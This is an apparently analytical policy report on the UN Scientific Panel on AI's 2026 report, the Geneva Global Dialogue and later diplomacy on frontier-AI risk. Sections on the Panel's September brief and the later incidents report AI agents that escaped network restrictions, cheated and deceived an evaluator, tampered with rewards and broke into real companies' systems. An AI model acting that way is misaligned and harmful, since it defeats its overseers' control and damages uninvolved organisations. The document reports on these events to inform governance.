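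The two statements are compatible. Bengio combined the finding about instructions with the sentence about catastrophic outcomes, which his colleagues had also accepted. But we can infer little about the danger from the lack of a guarantee alone, since engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fall either. They can estimate how often bridges of that type fail, but nobody has a comparable figure for advanced AI. A better summary would be that scientists can neither rule out a catastrophe nor calculate its probability.

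Ressa stayed closer to the text. Her three main points to reporters were that the pace of AI is not slowing, that power is concentrating and that control "is not guaranteed". Bengio told them that companies were worried about biological risks. This is true of several developers, but it is not a finding of the Panel.

Secretary-General António Guterres went further than either co-chair, telling governments "do not wait". He left the briefing before the co-chairs took questions, which he said was out of respect for the Panel's independence.

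### Computing power, users and languages

The evidence on inequality includes many more figures. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent. This is a better measure than the 2024 report's ranking of general supercomputers because it counts machines built for AI, though it misses any that their owners keep secret. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35 and institutions in all other countries produced 13. Private companies made 91 per cent of these models.

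The members wrote that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. They explained in a footnote that no one publishes a total across all providers. OpenAI reports nearly a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and other companies claim hundreds of millions each, but many people use more than one service. A billion is therefore a plausible minimum, based on the companies' own counts.

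People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimise AI models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel's members estimated that over 1,000 of the others already have the digital and social foundations needed to include them. They cited machine translation errors in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. "Smallpox" had become "syphilis", and "antibiotics" had become "insecticides", so patients were told that they had received insecticides intravenously.

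Most countries, "including many advanced economies", cannot assess frontier models, according to the executive summary. The Panel did not count these countries. Its figure of 118 countries outside the main governance discussions comes from a 2025 UN trade and development report. That figure matches the count in the 2024 Advisory Body report, so it is probably not new evidence.

The members did not assume that access to AI would be enough. An AI tool screened over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved patients' sight because clinics were already there to treat them. In a trial in Türkiye, nearly a thousand secondary pupils practised mathematics with or without AI. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but worse in a later test. A tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results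 by 127 per cent and reduced the harm to later test results.

### How much space each subject gets

A rough count of the words between the executive summary and the references gives these shares:

| Subject | Share of the main text |
|---|---|
| Unequal access, languages and uses of AI in development | About 25% |
| Human rights, information and children | About 20% |
| Loss of control, deception and oversight of agents | About 6% |
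| Cyberattacks | About 5% |
| Biological misuse | Under 1% |

The rest covers AI science, the economy, the environment and governance. The boundaries between these topics are debatable, but no reasonable division would give frontier risk more space than development. In the executive summary, which ministers are more likely to read, the paragraph on catastrophic outcomes and control takes up about a tenth of the words.

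These proportions weaken the complaint by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues that the Panel heavily emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk. But the complaint does not depend only on length, because the members made general-purpose AI the report's main topic and gave agents an entire chapter. The launch also made the warnings about control far more prominent than they are in the report itself.

The members connected risk with development more than the Advisory Body had in 2024. They pointed out that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. A safeguard that works in London may therefore fail in a rural clinic in Tigray. They observed that a government relying on foreign models can gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. They also counted national AI safety institutes as a form of capacity-building,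 which could let a government ask for development money for testing.

A developer in a poorer country can download an open-weight model, adapt it to local needs and keep sensitive data at home, and nobody can cut off access. For the same reasons, the original developer has almost no way to prevent misuse. The Panel's members rated closed models best at preventing misuse, but judged even the protection these offer "currently insufficient". They did not propose a capability level above which developers should stop publishing models.

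The Panel gave poor evidence for one important claim, that the global South is especially vulnerable to the misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. It cited a dataset of stereotypes in many languages, which has little to do with cyberattacks or epidemics. The claim is still plausible, since a country with few security engineers will recover more slowly from an attack. The Panel applied this reasoning to misuse, but not explicitly to an AI agent that had escaped its operators' control.

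### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

In February, five months before the Panel's report, Bengio and colleagues published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Like the Panel's members, they had full discretion over the content.

| | International AI Safety Report | Preliminary Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
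| Authors | Over 100 contributing experts, led by Bengio | 40 members, with Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs |
| Role of governments | 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominate an adviser | The Assembly appoints the members and hears from the co-chairs |
| Subject | Capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI |

The Safety Report has more specialists and a narrower subject than the Panel, so it is the better starting point for an official who needs technical detail on loss of control. The Panel's advantage is political, because a delegate from one of the many countries without a seat among the Safety Report's advisers can cite the Panel's findings as the work of a body her government helped create.

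The Panel's report draws on the Safety Report, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. The Panel's members cited the Safety Report seven times and its 2025 update once. They relied on it for the statement that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill, for their description of alignment problems (including loss of control) and for the idea of an evidence dilemma. On these points the Panel mostly brought conclusions that experts had already reached to a wider audience.

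The Panel's report also does not say whether existing systems could cause a loss-of-control disaster. The Singapore Consensus stated in 2025 that they could not yet do so, but readers of the Panel's 2026 report cannot tell whether its members thought this was still true, thought it had changed, or could not agree.

### The evidence dilemma

The members wrote that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" (an "evidence challenge" on the Panel's website). Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

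Evidence about AI systems can quickly go out of date. The Panel's members cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, if researchers spent a year studying how often agents that can handle two-hour tasks disobey their operators, the newest agents could handle tasks of about seven to sixteen hours by the time the study was published. If a government then took another year to pass a law, agents could handle tasks of roughly 20 to 130 hours, and the law would be based on evidence about systems that companies had largely replaced. The trend may not last, and it covers only software work, but even a much slower one would outpace most legislatures.

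Besides speed, the members listed other reasons why evidence is late or of poor quality. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests, and they score almost perfectly on a growing number of them, so the results no longer distinguish between very capable systems. Developers hold most of the data and design most of the safety tests. Researchers also lack good methods for testing agents that work for hours without supervision or interact with one another.

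The Panel wrote that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", but it did not sort risks by whether they can be reversed. Publishing an open model that turns out to help people make pathogens is irreversible. A rule about chatbot advice is easier to change, because the company can update the system overnight. Governments therefore have more reason to act on weak evidence about open models than about chatbots.

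Acting early also has drawbacks, which the members gave less attention. In discussing children, they noted that a ban on generative AI for everyone under 18 would also remove useful tools for education and health care. Similarly, requiring licences for all powerful models might protect the public, but it could also entrench the few companies able to afford the paperwork, a concentration the members criticised at length.

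The members considered the dilemma serious "but not insurmountable". They suggested shortening the delay with tests in realistic settings, methods for looking inside a model for signs of dishonesty, and continued monitoring after release. They did not say what a government should do while it waits for the results.

### Why the Panel made no recommendations

Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked about this gap. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel had not advised on whether an international body should examine AI models before their release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role, and that doing so would make its work "very politicized" and its members less able to provide scientific evidence. Ressa conceded that the answer might sound like "a cop-out", but argued that a report without prescriptions could be useful in Washington, Beijing and Manila.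 Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, reported that the co-chairs saw the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere.

Their defence is sound in principle, and the resolution would not have allowed them to answer Elizondo with a plan. But they applied the rule unevenly. On chatbots and young people, they wrote that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems. On disinformation, they called the move from moderating content to regulating how systems spread it the "most urgent governance shift required". On agents, they wrote that the change "demands action" but asked for softer measures, including better collaboration with the operators of critical infrastructure and measurable standards for human oversight.

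They also came close to answering Elizondo's question. They compared AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, and wrote that without similar assessment, safety would depend largely on developers' goodwill. This can easily be read as an argument for outside testing. If the members could support legal incentives to protect teenagers, they could also have set out the main options for testing frontier models, with the evidence for and against each, and left the choice to governments.

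Tucker and colleagues make the strongest scientific criticism, objecting to the members' method and their reliance on companies for evidence. The Mythos box and the unsourced statements on loss of control and biological misuse support this criticism. Ressa's description of the report as a floor answers people who found the warnings too mild, but it doesn't help sceptics who want to check them. Sceptics would need better citations, which the members could add by 2027 without a change to their mandate.

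### The first thematic brief

The members had planned briefs on the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments and several other topics, with room for more. Events led the Panel to make loss of control the subject of its first brief, published on 21 September 2026. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief deals with AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity work.

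Between May and July 2026, the agents got around network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, other research, and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

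The timing illustrates the evidence dilemma. Some of these events began while the members were still writing about laboratory experiments, and the report they published on 1 July describes none of the events.

In the brief, the Panel defined loss of control, which it had not done in July. It uses the term for cases where people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. By that definition the incident was probably not a full loss of control, because people did stop the agents. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), makes a more careful claim. In it, Bengio said that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. He stressed that this had happened in "a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were in training and evaluation,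 but the damage reached another company, which should not happen in a laboratory experiment.

The members offered two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that OpenAI and others neglected basic cybersecurity, and that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. The brief describes two ways this can begin. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in training in a way its developers did not intend, such as by exploiting a fault in the test instead of solving the problem. In reward tampering, it interferes with the scoring itself. If training rewards either behavior, the system may continue it in later work.

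The readings lead to different remedies. If the safeguards were poor, companies can build better ones. If training produces agents that look for ways around safeguards, better ones may work only until a more capable agent arrives. The press release states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which is a strong conclusion to draw from one incident, even with other research behind it. The members were more measured about the future. They did not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, nor did they treat that uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control.

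The brief makes no recommendations either, but it sets out options, which the report did not do for frontier models. It reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous systems, through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Qinghua Lu, one of the Panel's few safety specialists, warned in the press release that these practices might not be enough as agents become more capable. Panel members also observed that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. This is a strong argument for the shared incident reporting that the Advisory Body proposed in 2024 and the negotiators left out of the resolution.

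## What have governments done with the Panel's findings?

Governments welcomed the Preliminary Report of July 2026 and mostly used the parts that supported what they already wanted. At the first Dialogue, in Geneva, the Group of 77 cited the Panel on the concentration of computing power but did not mention its warnings about controlling AI. A few leaders, including the prime minister of Eswatini, did discuss control. Within weeks, two AI companies disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. The most prominent diplomatic responses came in the Security Council and in a new exchange between the United States and China, rather than in the Dialogue, which will not meet again until 2027.

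### One week in September 2025

The Dialogue formally began at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, during the week when world leaders gather for the General Assembly. IISD (2025) reported that member states, UN agencies and others described there what they expected from the first full session. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" that met developing countries' needs, such as finance, technology transfer and fair access to data. The Group of 77 mentioned managing risks once, in a list of things that scientific advice would help its members do.

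Three days earlier, Maria Ressa had announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in a speech at the Assembly. More than 200 public figures, including Yoshua Bengio, signed it. They asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never do with it. The organisers' examples included systems that copy themselves without permission and systems that people cannot shut down at once. Ressa and Bengio joined the Panel five months later and now co-chair it. A government that dislikes the Panel's warnings can point out that both co-chairs had already called for binding limits, although the other 38 members had to accept the report too.

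On 24 September, between those two events, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control and govern AI centrally. On 20 February 2026, at the latest of the summits that began at Bletchley, held in New Delhi, he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In the same speech, published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity".

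Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the United States was still open to some cooperation on risk, according to a State Department official. The administration mainly objected to giving international organisations authority over standards that Russia and China could help to shape.

### Preparing the first session

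The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first Dialogue. They consulted governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups from January 2026 and collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the organisers. Most other groups put safety first.

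The split was between governments and nearly everyone else, which complicates the usual picture of rich countries worrying about safety and poor countries worrying about access. But it is weak evidence about views on loss of control, because "safety" also covers fraud and harm to children, and the people who write to a UN consultation are not a random sample.

The co-chairs grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes: opportunities, the gap in access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights together with human oversight. According to the programme on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the sessions on opportunities and on the gap in access ran at the same time, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. The ministers had a separate session titled "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches", so a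 minister who wanted to talk about losing control of AI had to depart from the announced subject.

### How the Panel presented its report

The UN sent the Preliminary Report to all 193 member states before the meeting, and on 6 July delegates found a copy on their chairs. The Panel had an hour, and the UN's automatic transcript of the morning, *Setting the Scene*, records how its members used it.

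Bengio spoke about control, repeating the Panel's warnings that nobody can guarantee that AI will follow instructions and that frontier models can deceive the people testing them. He then said he was giving his own opinion, called the current path "seriously dangerous" and told member states to "wake up".

Ressa chose three small findings because, she said, the big picture can hide the people inside it. They were the Tigrinya medical mistranslations, the 27-year-old software flaw that an AI model found, and the death of a 14-year-old boy after months of conversation with a chatbot. All three are easier to grasp than a warning about autonomous agents, but none involves a system that resists its operators.

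Seven members then presented the working groups' findings. The speaker for the security group listed loss of control among alignment failures, alongside bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He also said that the world "most urgently" needed coordinated international standards, which is in effect a recommendation, and one that Washington opposes. Song Haitao, who presented the governance group's work in Chinese, gave China's cooperation with the UN as an example of how to help developing countries. This would be routine from a Chinese diplomat, but Song serves in a personal capacity, so his remark will not reassure governments that already doubt the Panel's independence.

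Secretary-General Guterres, who spoke before the Panel did, put safety first among four priorities. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", with shared methods of evaluating and verifying risks. This was the most specific request about frontier AI at the opening ceremony. He also used the phrase "red lines", but more narrowly than Ressa's petition did. His examples were that AI must never entrench discrimination and that people must make the decisions in justice, health care and policing. He did not mention systems that copy themselves or resist being switched off.

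Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) left out much of this, reporting Guterres's remarks on safety mainly as a call to protect children from manipulation and abuse.

### What the first speakers took up

The table covers the first eleven statements in the ministers' session on 6 July, in speaking order, taken from the UN's automatic transcript. Presidents and prime ministers spoke early, so this sample favours countries that sent one. It includes no separate statement by India, Brazil or a small island state, although both countries and most small island states belong to the Group of 77. The last three rows add the European Union, the United States and China. Those entries rely on summaries, so a speaker marked "none reported" may still have raised the subject.

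| Speaker | Loss of control or catastrophic harm | Capacity-building |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | None | None for other countries |
| El Salvador | None; human judgement in decisions that affect rights | Yes |
| Georgia | Yes, "existential risks" | None |
| Libya | None | Yes, especially for Africa |
| Luxembourg | In passing, as possible "superintelligence" | None; benefits for all countries |
| Eswatini | Yes, AI developing outside human authority | Yes |
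| Poland | None | None for other countries |
| Kazakhstan | None | Yes, through two regional centres |
| Lesotho | None; human oversight where AI affects rights | Yes, its first priority |
| Group of 77 and China | None; human oversight in the written text | Yes, its main subject |
| Group of Friends on AI capacity-building | None; sharing of safety tests | Yes, its main subject |
| European Union | None reported; a "race to the bottom" | Yes, in the May consultations |
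| United States | None reported | None reported |
| China | None reported | Yes, "Bridging AI Divides" |

Seven of the eleven speakers asked for or offered capacity-building. Two raised loss of control or existential risk beyond a passing mention, and only Eswatini addressed both.

Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said that AI systems must not regulate themselves or "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". That is closer to the Panel's concern than anything else in the sample, because it is about what an AI system might do and not only how people use it. He also wanted rules that governments could audit and enforce, at home and across borders. In the same five-minute speech, he asked for computing power, research capacity and local data for small developing states. Eswatini has just over a million people and no frontier developer. One speech is weak evidence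 about African governments in general, but it fits the Advisory Body's 2024 poll, in which African experts gave loss of control higher scores than Western experts did.

Mikheil Kavelashvili, the president of Georgia, called AI an "autonomous force" and said that preventing existential risks was decisive for a secure future. When he warned about losing control, he feared that AI would take over language and culture from human beings, rather than that an agent would escape its operators, though he also asked for AI systems that match human values.

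Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, thanked the Panel and said that governments must be ready to set binding international rules where voluntary principles fail. His example was military AI, which the Dialogue's mandate excludes.

The Group of 77 made the most direct use of the report. Its delegate, from Uruguay, said the Panel had confirmed with scientific evidence many concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process, and she listed the concentration of computing power, data, models and expertise. Her description fits about a quarter of the report. The South Centre, a research organisation run jointly by developing countries, opened its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by saying that AI is "first and foremost a development issue", almost the same words the Group had used.

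The organisers gave each bloc five minutes and then switched off the microphone. According to the transcript, they cut off Uruguay's delegate during the last of her four proposals. In the full text that the Group of 77 published, the paragraph on human oversight, safeguards and "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI comes after that point, so the ministers in the hall seem not to have heard the only part of the statement that touched on control.

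Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which it founded with China in 2024. It proposed that countries share risk assessment tools and safety test results, which could matter for frontier risk. It also asked governments to proceed from the premise that AI "is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology", although the Panel had told the same audience earlier that morning that nobody could guarantee this. The quotation comes from a transcript made by software, which may have turned an aim into a statement of fact.

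*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, summarised the American and European speeches at the Dialogue in Geneva. The United States had called the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate in February, but it sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The EU had been more specific in May, saying that institutions must prepare for agentic AI, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*.

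Some governments were more eager to use AI agents than to discuss their dangers. The United Arab Emirates told the Dialogue that it would bring agentic AI into half of its government operations within two years, according to WAM's *On behalf of UAE President, Omar Sultan Al Olama participates* (2026). Its minister asked other countries to regulate the effects of AI rather than the technology. This can work for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because officials can see the effect and correct it, but the effects of an agent that hides what it is doing may appear only after its operators can no longer stop it.

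The clearest disagreement in Geneva was about human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found no reference to human rights in the statements of the Group of 77, the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay evidently made the point in its own statement but not in the one it read for the Group. The only recurring theme the analysis found that could lead to commitments was access to AI together with the ability to govern it. It also found very little in the statements on which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace and security.

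### What Geneva produced

The Dialogue's formal result is a summary by the two co-chairs, which does not commit any government. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), the Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. CADE's list of recurring themes includes the gap in access, investment in capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation, but not loss of control.

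Most of the practical work that UN officials announced in Geneva also concerned capacity. They presented an expanded online directory of the UN's AI projects. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, a UNESCO official says that 66 UN bodies run 623 capacity-building initiatives, but only 87 involve more than one body. Guterres said that more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a network on AI capacity-building, and that he would soon send the Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. The network and the fund were both in the Advisory Body's 2024 report but were dropped before the 2025 resolution, so the development half of that report is being revived outside that resolution. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the president of the Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, told reporters that the fund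 would go to the 81st session, which opened in September 2026, and that it was too early to discuss figures.

The most concrete safety proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge for companies. Guterres asked them to prove that a system is safe before children can use it, to stop AI from producing sexual images of children, and to connect children in distress with a human. Baerbock urged governments to act on child protection without waiting for 193 states to agree. Neither proposed a comparable pledge for frontier systems, such as independent testing before a company gives an agent access to the internet. Child safety is an easier subject for diplomats because the victims are identifiable, the evidence already exists, and no government wants to argue against protecting children.

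Experts whom Brookings convened two weeks later were divided over the Dialogue. Some told Tanner and colleagues that the Panel's report had extended the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security. Others thought the talks were still abstract and saw no clear way forward.

### After the test agents reached real systems

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that agents it was testing had probably done it. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, within a week of the Dialogue's close. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that staff had misconfigured. Those tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations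 during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

The April date is awkward for the UN process because Anthropic had published nothing about the intrusions when ministers met in Geneva, and no UN body had the right to ask about them. Delegates discussed the Panel's laboratory examples when they could have discussed real intrusions.

The Panel answered on 21 September with its brief on loss of control. Two days later the heads of two leading American developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, told the Security Council that their technology could put everyone at risk, the Associated Press reported. Almost exactly a year earlier, Kratsios had rejected international control of AI in the same room.

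Unlike the Dialogue, the Council can pass binding resolutions and discuss military AI. But the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based, can each veto its resolutions. The Council could become the place where governments respond to a disaster, but it is a poor place to write testing rules that the two countries have not already accepted.

The United States and China made their own arrangement on 25 September. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement, published the next day, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November. The Panel's brief came out four days before the agreement, but nothing on the public record suggests that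 the brief caused it.

The incident channel resembles the information-sharing that the Advisory Body proposed in 2024 and that negotiators left out of the UN resolution, but it has two members instead of 193. Two may be enough to prevent an accident at a frontier developer. The channel does less for another country whose hospital or bank an escaped agent has entered, because that country would depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on the warning, and neither has promised to do so.

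Other talks had moved outside the UN before the incidents. Tanner and colleagues list several from the summer:

- The leaders of the Group of Seven met AI executives in France in June, and their discussions of AI covered the sharing of incidents.
- An American executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release.
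- Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal.
- The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in June that favours a growth-oriented approach to AI.

El Salvador belongs to the American-led initiative behind that last statement, as its vice president told the Dialogue while El Salvador was co-chairing it. Small states evidently see no need to choose one forum. But the American access scheme lets a single government see frontier models before their release, which no UN body can do.

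It is too early to know whether the incidents have changed what states are willing to say at the UN. States gave their fullest set of positions on frontier AI on 6 and 7 July, before anyone had disclosed the incidents. Since then, the clearest change has been in the Panel, which set aside its planned topics to write about control first. The common text on AI that governments will have to negotiate in 2027 will be a better test than more speeches.

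### What 2027 could produce

| Step | Date | Who decides the content | Could it include a commitment on frontier risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China exchange | Next due by November 2026 | The two governments | Yes, but only between them |
| The Panel's full report | By the second Dialogue | The 40 members | No, it can only supply evidence |
| Second Dialogue, New York | Possibly 3 and 4 May 2027 | Speakers, then the co-chairs in their summary | Only if governments volunteer one |
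| Consultations on "common understandings" | 2027 | Governments, by agreement | Yes, as a political promise |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact | Assembly's 82nd session, from September 2027 | Member states | Yes, as a political promise |

Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave the likely dates in Geneva. His office will take over organising the Dialogue from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, so it will run the secretariats of both the Dialogue and the Panel. Guterres, who started the process in 2023, leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor may care about it less.

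The deadline in Ressa's petition is the end of 2026, four months before the second Dialogue. If governments want to agree on red lines by then, they will have to do so in another forum.

In the consultations on common understandings, governments must try to write a shared position on AI governance for the first time since they created the two bodies. Any government can withhold agreement, which favours subjects that nobody opposes. Judging by Geneva, these are access to AI, skills and the protection of children.

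A ban on uncontrollable AI systems has little chance at the United Nations. Eswatini and Luxembourg wanted binding rules, but the United States rejects global governance of AI outright, and most of the other speakers did not mention the subject.

Governments are more likely to promise to share information about serious AI incidents, because several already hold similar positions. The Group of Friends, which China helped to found, wants countries to share safety tests and risk assessment tools. The American official who opposed global standards in June saw value in coordinating on real-world harms, and a break-in at a real company is such a harm. The Group of Seven has discussed incident sharing, and the Panel's September brief gives a scientific argument for it. Developing countries could ask for training in return, so that their engineers can act on warnings. One sentence in the common understandings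 might be enough to start, for example that governments will tell one another when an AI agent enters systems outside its test environment.

Such a promise would not be binding, companies would still decide what to tell their governments, and the United States might prefer to keep the subject in its private channel with China. It would also not stop a developer from building a dangerous system. But it would cover near misses, which the Advisory Body's version did not, and every country could receive the warnings.

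States could repeat such a promise in the review of the Compact, with the authority of the whole Assembly. They will also have to decide there what happens to the Dialogue. Participants in the Brookings meeting noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, while the Panel's members serve until 2029. More than 500 of the written submissions before Geneva asked for the process to continue. If states let the Dialogue lapse anyway, the Panel could go on publishing, but it would regularly reach governments only through its co-chairs' briefings to the Assembly.
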